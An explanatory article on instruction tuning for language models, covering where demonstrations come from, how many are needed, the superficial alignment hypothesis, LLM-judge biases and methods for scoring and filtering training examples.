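# Demonstration quality, diversity and differing demonstrators in instruction tuning

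## What instruction tuning is and where its demonstrations come from

Instruction tuning is a stage in training a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that can already continue almost any text plausibly and train it on requests paired with answers until it answers in the same manner. Each pair is called a demonstration. The demonstrator is whoever produced the answer, which may be a paid annotator, a forum user or another language model. A collection may hold a thousand demonstrations or a million. Good demonstrations are expensive to write, so developers have to decide whether to pay for more, better or more varied ones.

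Instruction tuning starts with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its only task is to estimate which token comes next. Doing that well takes a great deal of knowledge, but it does not make the model helpful. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, because web pages do both. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

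### How supervised fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows the gap by imitation. The training software feeds the model a prompt followed by the demonstrator's response. At each position in the response the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software looks up the probability of the token that the demonstrator actually wrote. It then adds up a penalty, the loss:

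L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the response, and the sum covers the whole response. A token the model gave probability 1 adds nothing, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. The software calculates how to adjust each of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to reduce L, makes a small change, and moves on to the next batch of demonstrations. The prompt usually serves only as context. For instance, in *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) computed the loss on the response turns alone.

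A good response to the prompt "What is the capital of Tanzania?" might be "Dodoma. It replaced Dar es Salaam, which is still the largest city." A bad one might be "great question!! its Dar es Salaam i think, theres loads about it online." Training on the good response makes the model more likely to name Dodoma, and also to answer briefly, put the answer first and add one useful fact. Training on the bad one makes it more likely to name the wrong city, be overly enthusiastic, hedge and leave out apostrophes. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so it rewards each token the demonstrator wrote, whether or not the response is good.

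The bad response may even have the stronger effect, because training penalizes the model most for tokens it gave a low probability. If the base model already gave "Dodoma" a high probability, the good demonstration teaches it little about the fact and mostly teaches a manner of answering, while the bad one trains it away from a correct answer.

A response's length can also affect how much it counts in training. If the software sums the loss over all the tokens in a batch, a response of 1,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 100. If it averages within each response first, the two count equally. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, found that a common software library shifted between the two schemes depending on how it split up a batch. They chose the sum, which generally gave better results in their early mixtures.

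A low loss is also a poor guide to good answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass over their demonstrations, but they made 16 passes because human raters kept preferring the later versions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, likewise found that perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, did not track the quality of the model's answers, so they chose among saved versions of their model by hand.

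### Who writes the demonstrations

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen for doing well on a screening test of their sensitivity to different groups' preferences and their ability to spot harmful output. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set had about 13,000 prompts, some from customers trying out earlier models and others written by the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this process tunes the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

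Demonstrations taken from forums are cheaper, but forum users wrote them for each other. Zhou and colleagues, best known for arguing that 1,000 examples are enough, took 750 of theirs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit community for short fiction. From Stack Exchange they kept only top answers that readers had scored at least 10, that were between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and that neither used the first person nor referred to other answers. They chose the Reddit examples by hand, since the most upvoted replies there are often jokes. Much of this filtering concerns style more than correctness. Response length also varies a lot by source. wikiHow supplied a fifth of the examples but about half of all response tokens, based on the average lengths that Zhou and colleagues report.

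Volunteers can also write demonstrations. For *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 13,500 volunteers through a web app and collected 161,443 messages in 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings that the volunteers gave one another's work. A small number of power users wrote a significant share of the messages, so the collection is less varied than one would expect from so many contributors. Kilcher and colleagues also suspected that some contributors had used automated tools.

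Demonstrations can also come from other models. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started from 175 human-written examples, fed samples of them to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and had it write more instructions and answer them. This produced 52,000 demonstrations for under $500. The small model they trained on these gave shorter answers than ChatGPT because text-davinci-003 did. It also wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, a mistake that could have come from the base model or from the demonstrations. In *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a trade-off in which the quality of machine-written sets is limited by the model that wrote them, while hand-curated sets carry their curators' biases.

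Some projects still employ people to write demonstrations. PLLuM, a Polish government project to build language models, employed over 50 annotators on proper contracts to write them in Polish. All were graduates, mostly in linguistics or other humanities, with computer scientists for the technical material. New annotators trained for four weeks on written guidelines that the team kept revising, and met weekly after that. A senior annotator with a doctorate reviewed every item and returned comments. Pęzik and colleagues chose not to compute agreement scores, the usual check on annotation work, because these suit tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as labelling or rating. Two people asked to write an email will write different ones, and both may be fine. The argument is sound, but without scores outsiders have no figure for how consistent the corpus is.

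The team went to this trouble to get natural Polish. A GPT-4-style email in Polish opened with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which no Polish writer would use, and used English punctuation in the greeting and sign-off. Fewer than 100 well-written emails were enough to correct these conventions in PLLuM's own models. Still, humans wrote only about half of the 77,574 training examples. The team used templates to convert another 44% from existing language datasets, and 7% came from other models.

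### What one training set contains

Pęzik and colleagues surveyed the field and found that most developers who release a model do not release its demonstrations. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Lambert and colleagues published all 939,344 of its SFT examples, divided into seven groups.

| Group | Examples | Share | Largest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 334,252 | 36% | Machine-written problems |
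| Coding | 142,275 | 15% | Evol CodeAlpaca, a public coding set |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12% | Real users' conversations with GPT-4 |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 12% | Two sets of harmful and harmless requests, equal in size |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11% | FLAN v2, a compilation of older language tasks |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 11% | Aya, a multilingual set |
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | 3% | Machine-written requests with checkable constraints |

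These came from a pool of 23,327,961 candidate prompts. Most of the discarded prompts were from one maths collection, which supplied 21,972,791 of the candidates and from which Lambert and colleagues used 50,000. They kept about two thirds of the rest. They chose the proportions by experiment, building the best mixture they could for each skill separately, combining the mixtures, and then adding or removing datasets where the combined model lagged.

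The responses come from people and several language models. Where a human or a leading model had already answered a prompt, Lambert and colleagues generally kept the answer. Where there was no answer, or a weaker model had written it, they usually had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a new one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs for the new coding problems. To vary the machine-written prompts, the team asked for each one from the viewpoint of an invented persona, one of about 250,000. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) later used a language model to label the whole set. They found that 95% of the examples are a single question and answer, and that about a tenth of the prompts were rated poor or very poor.

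SFT is now rarely the last training step. In Tülu 3, as in most recent recipes, preference training follows, in which the model sees two responses to one prompt and learns to favour the one a judge preferred. Tülu 3 then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a reward when, for example, it solves a maths problem correctly. For the smallest Tülu 3 model, with 8 billion weights, the average score across Lambert and colleagues' tests was 60.6 after SFT, 64.7 after preference training and 65.1 after reinforcement learning. Its scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, were 12.4, 33.5 and 34.5. A finished assistant's performance is therefore weak evidence about its demonstrations, and comparisons are cleaner when training stops after SFT.

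### Quality, diversity and authorship

Arguments about "good data" tend to conflate three things. Response quality is whether an individual answer is correct, complete and clear. Prompt diversity is how much of the range of possible user requests the whole dataset covers. Differences among demonstrators are how much the writers of the answers differ in habits, knowledge and judgement.

Quality, diversity and differences between demonstrators can each vary without the others. The wikiHow articles in *LIMA* are almost all well written, but every prompt is a how-to question. An unfiltered sample of Stack Exchange has wide-ranging questions but answers of uneven quality. Two annotators may both write excellent responses to a broad range of prompts, but one may be terse and the other chatty, or one may decline a request that the other fulfils. Their combined work would pass any check on quality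 or diversity but still train the model towards conflicting behaviours.

Quality, diversity and differences between demonstrators are hard to separate in real datasets. Zhou and colleagues compared Stack Exchange with wikiHow to test the effect of diversity, but acknowledged that the two sources might differ in other ways. The wikiHow responses in their training set are more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange ones. Djuhera and colleagues graded prompts and responses separately and found that, in single-question examples, vague prompts tend to come with worse responses. Filtering by prompt quality therefore also filters by response quality, and vice versa.

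### How researchers measure the result

The most direct test is to show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, SFT beat the base model, even when the base model was given a well-chosen prompt, and reinforcement learning beat SFT. The contractors who judged the responses agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a narrow win means little.

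Human raters are slow and costly, so much of the research instead uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares responses. Early judges had a reputation for favouring long answers, which could skew comparisons between training sets whose answers differ in length. The recent evidence is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of response pairs with human verdicts. The correlation between extra length and winning was below 0.011 for every judge, whereas large effects were reported in 2023.

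In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) padded answers to nearly three times their length without adding substance, so a fair judge should call a tie. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards brevity at −0.12. All five are also among the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, so the disagreement between the two studies must come from the tests. Soumik used only 50 pairs, but they isolate padding, whereas ordinary pairs differ in many ways besides length. Some judges therefore still seem to reward padding when little else separates two answers. Formatting swayed them more. Four of the five strongly preferred the same content with headings and bullet points,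 a preference that two human annotators barely shared.

Raw agreement with humans also overstates how well judges perform. Norman and colleagues calculate that 85% agreement on MT-Bench is only about 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some leaderboards, including AlpacaEval 2, now adjust for length.

Scoring on benchmarks with right answers doesn't depend on taste. These benchmarks include school maths problems, programs that must pass tests, and instructions that software can check, such as a demand for exactly three paragraphs. However, their test questions can leak into the training data. Lambert and colleagues searched their prompts for overlap with the test questions and had to delete 11.3% of one maths dataset. Benchmarks and judges can also give very different results for the same model. In the Tülu 3 comparison of small models, Magpie had the best AlpacaEval score,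 49.0, and the worst score on competition maths problems, 5.1. Lambert and colleagues caution, though, that many of the lowest scores reflect a failure to follow the required answer format.

Safety tests need to count both unsafe replies and false refusals (refusals of requests the model should have met), because a model that refused everything would give no unsafe replies. Pęzik and colleagues tested their models for unsafe replies with 18,656 harmful prompts and for false refusals with 9,724 harmless ones. After SFT, their largest model gave unsafe replies to 71% of the harmful prompts and refused 0.4% of the harmless ones. After preference training with a strong emphasis on safety, the figures were 0.8% and 5.2%.

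## How many demonstrations a model needs

In early 2023 developers mostly collected demonstrations in bulk. InstructGPT had used about 13,000, Alpaca used 52,000, and some public collections ran to millions. In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou and colleagues trained a model on only 1,000, and people often liked its answers as much as those of the leading chat assistants. Researchers have since argued about how far that result extends. It depends a great deal on what the developer wants the model to get better at.

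### LIMA's thousand examples

Forums supplied 750 of the examples. Zhou and colleagues wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, a public collection of language tasks, using one example from each of 50 tasks such as summarizing and paraphrasing. They wanted the prompts to vary as much as possible and the answers to sound alike. They wrote their own answers in the tone of a helpful assistant and often acknowledged the question before answering it, because early trials showed that a consistent format helped. Thirteen of the prompts were toxic or malicious, and their answers refuse at least part of the request and explain why.

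LIMA's base model was LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with 65 billion weights. Zhou and colleagues gave 300 new prompts to LIMA and five other models. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer next to another model's and picked the better one, or neither. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, the model that had written Alpaca's demonstrations.

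These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so raters still preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of cases. The fairest comparison is with a version of Alpaca that Zhou and colleagues built on the same 65B base model. Raters tended to prefer LIMA, although Alpaca had 52 times as many demonstrations, so a small set can beat a much larger one. But people wrote nearly all of LIMA's answers and a model wrote Alpaca's, so the comparison shows only that Alpaca's extra examples didn't make up for its other flaws, not that they were useless.

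Zhou and colleagues also checked 50 of LIMA's answers by hand and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements and 25 were excellent. On 20 prompts that resembled nothing in the training set, the failure rate was 20% rather than 12%, a small difference for so few prompts. One group of the researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote most of the test prompts, but the groups had been in contact beforehand, so the test was probably a little easier than it looks. Zhou and colleagues warned that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

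### Varying diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues ran experiments on a smaller LLaMA model with 7 billion weights. They used at least 2,000 examples each time, because training on 1,000 was less stable at this size. They sampled five answers to each test prompt and had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 6.

LIMA tested prompt diversity by training one model on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, where the questions range widely, and another on 2,000 from wikiHow, where they are all how-to questions. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. But the wikiHow answers are also much longer, which may have affected the result a lot. The training software cut off any text at 2,048 tokens, and LIMA's wikiHow answers average 1,811, so many of them probably ended mid-article. That alone could make a model score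 badly. Later researchers have run better-controlled tests of diversity.

To test answer quality, LIMA compared training on filtered Stack Exchange answers with training on an unfiltered sample from the same site. The model trained on filtered answers scored 0.5 points higher. Using a single source makes the comparison cleaner, but the filter also removed short answers and first-person answers. Some of the half point may therefore come from longer, more impersonal answers rather than better ones.

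LIMA increased the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples 16-fold, and the score stayed flat. People who say that more data doesn't help usually have this finding in mind, but it rests on one website, one small model and one weak judge.

The judge's instructions make the flat line less surprising. Only answers that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists can get the top grade, and an equally insightful answer with poor organization gets a 5. Factual accuracy isn't in the criteria for any of the six grades. If the first 2,000 examples had already taught the model to write long, well-organized answers, further examples could have made it more accurate without changing the score much.

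Stronger judges have a similar weakness. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four LLM judges to rate answers for completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and then give an overall verdict. On average, the style rating correlated with the verdict at 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match, and the correctness rating at 0.881. The researchers then altered the answers of the best-scoring model. Adding one important factual error to every answer cut the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone without changing the facts cut it by 96%.

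Feuer and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3 8B that developers had fine-tuned on different public datasets, using 19 benchmarks with right answers. Models trained on larger datasets scored better on knowledge, instruction following and safety, and the only exception was the measure scored by an LLM judge. They explicitly disagreed with *LIMA*, concluding that dataset size and prompt diversity predict the results better than curation method does.

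That conclusion is also stronger than the evidence supports. Public datasets differ in size, source, subject and author, and the biggest ones tend to be the most varied, so Feuer and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of size. Their own results include a counterexample. A model trained on MetaMath, a set of 400,000 maths problems, scored 3.3 on their maths tests, lower than the 3.5 scored by a model trained on 106,000 general demonstrations.

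### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, because a format is quick to learn.

There is good evidence that pretraining supplies most of what a chat assistant needs. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, deleted the prompts from three datasets, including LIMA's, and trained models on the answers alone. The models never saw a request paired with its answer, so this training couldn't have taught them to follow requests, but they still followed them. Human raters found acceptable 84% of the answers from a model with 2 billion weights and 90% of those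 from one with 9 billion, whereas the base models without this training rarely gave a valid answer.

Leaving out the prompts did make the model worse at following instructions. On a test that breaks each request into separate requirements, Llama 3.1 8B met 77% of them after normal instruction tuning on Alpaca's prompts and 69% after training on answers alone. Neither kind of training seems to have made the model more knowledgeable. Across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the base model averaged 59.9, compared with 56.2 after training on 52,000 ordinary demonstrations.

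But this was general chat data that wasn't designed to teach maths or facts, so the results don't rule out teaching them with demonstrations. They also don't show that a thousand demonstrations would be enough.

### How performance grows with the number of examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this directly. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples of one task at a time, or until the examples ran out, and scored them on benchmarks with right answers. Performance followed a power law:

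P = a · D^(1/b)

P is the score in percent and D is the number of examples. The constant a sets the overall level, and b sets how slowly the score grows. Multiplying the number of examples by ten multiplies the score by 10^(1/b), whatever the starting point, so extra data helps little when b is large. The table gives values for Llama 3 8B, calculated from the constants that Raghavendra and colleagues fitted.

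| Task | b | Increase in score from ten times the data | Fitted score at 100 examples | Fitted score at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 7.66 | 35% | 36 | 48 |
| Questions needing several steps | 7.77 | 34% | 21 | 28 |
| Following precise instructions (Conifer data) | 11.90 | 21% | 46 | 56 |
| Following precise instructions (Dolly data) | 21.12 | 12% | 38 | 43 |
| Coding | 23.43 | 10% | 33 | 36 |

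The two rows on precise instructions use the same test, so the difference between them comes from the training data. Conifer's prompts contain many constraints, like the prompts in the test, while Dolly's are mostly plain questions. Extra examples help more when they train the skill being tested.

Under a power law, each gain also takes more demonstrations than the last. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 takes 900 new demonstrations, and the same proportional gain after that takes 9,000. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, since each curve is fitted to about five dataset sizes. For maths, the formula gives 48% at 1,000 examples, and Raghavendra and colleagues measured 46.5%. For the multi-step questions, it gives 28%, and they measured 36% on a test of only 100 questions.

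To see what models learned from the extra examples, they then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then barely changed, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. So the hypothesis describes the effect of the first 100 examples well but that of the next several thousand badly, at least for maths and multi-step questions.

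The same study shows most clearly how a preference test can hide this. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. On school maths, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. The researchers then compared the two models' answers using the measure that made *LIMA* famous, with GPT-4o as the judge and the instructions Zhou and colleagues had given their own raters. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%.

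Benchmark scores also depend on the format of the answer. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed only the form in which a base model had to answer, such as plain text or a labelled field. Its accuracy moved by up to 70 points on one test and by 22.5 on average across six. They also found that a skill could improve by more than 40 points in the format used for training and hardly at all in others. Some of the early gain on any benchmark therefore probably comes from the model learning how to present an answer. This matters less for the later gains that Raghavendra and colleagues report, because by then formatting errors had stopped falling.

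Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge, using 100 news events from after the model's training data ended. Before training on the events, the base model correctly answered 12% of questions that required combining an event with another fact. Training on the events raised that to 37%. A copy first trained on multi-step questions went from 27% to 55%. They took this as evidence that reasoning training helps a model absorb new facts, but the two gains, 25 and 28 points, are nearly the same. It is safer to conclude that demonstrations can add facts, contrary to the strictest reading of the hypothesis, and that reasoning training helps a model answer this kind of question both before and after it is trained on the events.

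### Measuring what pretraining and post-training add

Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, so their supporters and critics have often tested different claims. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a quantity. The complexity of a task T at a performance level δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

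C(T at δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solved 90% of school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to understand English, plan the steps and calculate. If the program can call a language model, it may need only a short prompt and a few lines of code. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write the complexity in that case as C(T at δ | θ), where θ is the model's weights, which don't count towards the program's length. Their version of the hypothesis is that many useful and complex tasks have a short program once a pretrained model is available.

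No method is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones in three ways. Some programs contained a prompt with a few worked examples. Others contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering. The rest contained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model. The researchers measured each program's length as the compressed size of the script and everything bundled with it, excluding the standard Python libraries.

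The programs they found were short. Without help, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school maths. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a paragraph of plain text, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. One of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The models needed a little over a megabyte to follow precise instructions as well as they could.

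Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared three stages of the same models: random weights, the end of pretraining, and the end of post-training, which covers instruction tuning and everything after it. For Olmo 3 7B, the best maths score that any program reached was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. Pretraining made the task possible, but getting the best score from the pretrained model took a long program of about 5 million bits. For the smaller SmolLM3, the maths score levelled off only at about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, program length made little difference beyond about 10,000 bits, because the model now contained most of what a long program had supplied.

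Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the power laws don't refute the hypothesis, because a task can need very little information to reach a good score and far more to reach the best one. This explains how a short prompt can transform a model while thousands of examples continue to improve it. The defence is reasonable, but it leaves out the part of the original claim that mattered to developers, that a small set of examples would be enough.

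SmolLM3's best maths score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after post-training, which suggests that post-training did more than bring out what the model could already do. However, the post-training data included training examples for both the maths and the instruction tests, which could account for part of the effect.

Program length, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured it, is also a poor guide to how many demonstrations to buy, because it leaves out the work of finding the program. For an adapter, they counted only its size, even if it was trained on an enormous dataset.

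### A curated set that lost to a larger one

*IKS-Instruct* is a useful check on the idea that trimming a dataset improves it. For that paper, Singaravelu, Muruganantham and colleagues (2026) built a seven-language dataset for teaching school subjects through Indian Knowledge Systems, such as Vedic recitation and arithmetic methods. They trained models with 7 billion weights on three versions of the dataset and tested them on 1,201 items, with five LLM judges scoring the answers out of 10.

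| Version | Examples | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 13,882 | 6.39 |
| Expanded | about 20,000 | 6.33 |
| Curated | 7,130 | 6.12 |

The expansion had added many machine-written maths demonstrations, a type with a 67% error rate before filtering. The team expected removing the bad material to help, so they cut 71% of the Vedic maths pairs and nearly half of the template-written pairs that cited no source text, and kept only examples that passed strict checks. The model got slightly worse, even though the data had improved by several measures.

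The result doesn't prove that curation hurts. Singaravelu and colleagues warn that gaps of 0.1 to 0.3 points are small relative to the noise in the judges' scores, and they treat the ranking as indicative only. The versions also differ in more than size and quality. About 61% of the moderate version is in Tamil, and the curated version includes 1,693 newly written pairs, so it is not just a cleaned subset.

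The curated version may have struggled because it had too few examples. The dataset covers 41 teaching techniques, and Singaravelu and colleagues estimate that a model needs roughly 200 to 500 good examples of each before it performs the technique reliably. That comes to at least 8,000 examples, more than the curated set had. Strict filtering can remove poor examples but leave too few good ones to cover everything the model has to learn.

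### Which goals need few examples and which need many

Models need the fewest demonstrations to learn manner, such as how to hold a conversation or lay out an answer. LIMA had no conversations in its training set, and in live chats it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46. Six examples with unusual layouts, such as a product page with set headings, improved its handling of other layouts, including that of a marketing plan, which was not among the examples. Refusing harmful requests took more examples. With 13, LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

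In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition* (2023), general chat scores rose quickly up to roughly 1,000 examples and slowly after that. Dong, Yuan and colleagues trained LLaMA models on fractions of three datasets, from 1/256 up to the whole. An LLM judge gave the chat scores, so part of the early plateau may come from the same preference for style that helped LIMA.

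Dong and colleagues found that maths performance kept improving with more data at every model size they tried. Coding improved steadily in the largest model, which had 33 billion parameters, but erratically in the smaller ones. Adding data from other subjects helped when there was little data of any kind and hurt when there was plenty. A developer who wants one model to be good at everything therefore can't simply combine the amounts of data that work best for each skill alone.

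Developers who run short of examples can repeat the ones they have, but the evidence on how well this works conflicts. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used business tasks in which every demonstration had already passed the customer's quality check, so adding examples changed only the quantity. Replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with new examples, up to 10,000 in total, lowered the loss on held-out examples in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite for training on long written-out reasoning. For a fixed amount of training, models did better on competition maths and hard science questions with more passes over fewer examples.

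The difference in measures may explain much of this. O'Neill and colleagues preferred fresh data because it gave lower loss, but loss is a poor guide to answer quality. In their own experiments on 5,000 examples, loss got worse after about two passes, while judged answer quality held steady or rose through eight. On one task, though, a model's score for following general instructions fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight, a drop that a benchmark of maths problems wouldn't detect. Repeating data therefore looks reasonable for a model used only for reasoning but risky for a general assistant.

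Narrow tasks vary so much in how many demonstrations they need that no single number is useful. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), where Qwen 3 8B was trained to extract overlapping, unique and conflicting information, a quarter of the training data gave most of the improvement that the full set did. When O'Neill and colleagues increased the examples for two tasks from 5,000 to 15,000, the loss fell by about 20% for one and 8% for the other. Those figures were nearly the same for models of 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, so the benefit of more examples depended much more on the task than on the size of the model.

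A model may need a minimum number of examples of an unfamiliar skill before it noticeably improves. *PhysFieldBench* (2026) tests whether models can interpret images of physical fields. Normalized accuracy was 1.7 after 450 training examples, 4.1 after 900 and 45.9 after 2,250, so a developer who stopped at 900 would have wrongly concluded that the data didn't work. Doubling the data to 4,500 examples added less than two points overall, because accuracy rose on tasks in the training set but fell from 25.8 to 16.2 on tasks outside it.

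## Scoring and filtering responses for quality

Developers often have far more demonstrations than they want to train on, so they must choose which to keep. Zhou and colleagues filtered answers partly by hand, and training on the filtered answers worked better than training on unfiltered ones. Reading tens of thousands of answers is slow, so other researchers have looked for ways to score each example with software. The developer scores every available demonstration and trains only on the top few per cent.

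Nearly all of these scores have, in their inventors' own tests, selected subsets that produced better models than training on the full pool. This is weaker evidence for the scores than it seems, because a random subset can also beat the full pool, and the scores often disagree about which examples are good.

### Ratings from a language model

The obvious way to score responses is to have another model rate them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each of Alpaca's 52,002 responses from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, about 18%, and trained LLaMA models on them with Alpaca's original settings.

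GPT-4 rated the resulting model, AlpaGasus, above Alpaca on all four sets of test prompts. It also rated AlpaGasus above a model trained on 9,000 random examples, so the gain didn't come just from using less data. Human raters agreed, but less decisively. On 160 prompts, AlpaGasus won 63 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 64.

Scores on benchmarks with right answers barely changed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the coding score rose from 11.7 to 12.2, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 40.9 to 38.8. The filter seems to have improved how the answers read much more than the model's knowledge or abilities.

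Chen and colleagues also tried a threshold of 4.0, which removed the lowest-rated 13,000 or so examples and kept 39,000. The resulting model beat Alpaca on only two of the four test sets. If bad answers had caused most of the harm, removing the worst quarter should have given most of the benefit. Since ChatGPT rated in half-point steps, the 30,000 examples that separate the two thresholds must all have scored exactly 4. These make up more than half the dataset, so the ratings can't rank it very well.

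Models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of the examples that passed the stricter filter did worse than the model trained on all 9,229. Matching Alpaca took about 6,000 examples.

### Trained scorers of complexity and quality

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, also found that ChatGPT gives most examples similar scores when it sees them one at a time. Their method, DEITA, gets finer distinctions by having ChatGPT compare several versions of the same example. They built a scorer for the complexity of prompts in three steps:

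1. They took 2,000 Alpaca examples and had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt five times, making it harder each time by, for instance, adding a constraint or a reasoning step.
2. They showed ChatGPT all six versions together and had it rank and score them.
3. They trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights to predict the score from the prompt, so that they could score a large pool without paying for more ChatGPT calls.

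They built the quality scorer in the same way, except that ChatGPT improved the response and the scorer read both prompt and response. The combined score is the product of the two:

s = c × q

Here c is complexity and q is quality. Multiplying them favours examples that do fairly well on both. An example with scores of 3.5 and 3.5 gets 12.25, while one with 5 and 2 gets 10, although both pairs add up to 7. For a conversation, Liu and colleagues added up the scores of the turns, which favours long conversations. They then went through the examples from the highest score down, skipping any that were too similar to one they had already chosen, until they had enough.

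On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 6.46 after training on 6,000 examples selected with the DEITA method from a pool of 300,000, and 5.84 after training on 6,000 random ones. Training on 3,000 selected examples matched training on the full pool, and adding more eventually lowered the score.

The quality scorer probably gives higher scores to more detailed responses. ChatGPT was instructed to improve responses by making them more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed, so the scorer learned that better responses usually have more content.

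### Instruction-following difficulty

A rating from ChatGPT is the same whichever model the developer plans to train. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, instead measured how a particular model reacts to each example. Their score, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), compares the loss on the answer with and without the prompt:

IFD = L(answer | prompt) / L(answer)

L is the average loss per token. Suppose it is 2.4 for the answer alone and 1.8 for the answer when it follows the prompt. The IFD is then 1.8 / 2.4 = 0.75. The prompt makes the answer easier to predict, raising the typical probability of each token from about 9% to 17%.

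A low value, such as 0.3, means that the prompt makes the answer much easier to predict, as when a user asks the model to fix the punctuation in a sentence. A value near 1 means that the prompt hardly helps. Li and colleagues infer from this that the model hasn't yet learned to connect this kind of prompt with this kind of answer, so they train on the examples with the highest scores below 1. Above 1, the prompt makes the answer harder to predict, so they assume that the two don't belong together and discard the example. They would therefore rank an example scoring 0.99 near the top and discard one scoring 1.01, though the two may be almost equally good.

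Later papers usually divide perplexities instead of losses. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so the score in the example above becomes e^1.8 / e^2.4 = 0.55. The cut-off stays at 1, but the ranking of the examples can change. An answer with losses of 0.6 and 0.8 also has an IFD of 0.75 by the original formula, but 0.82 by the newer one.

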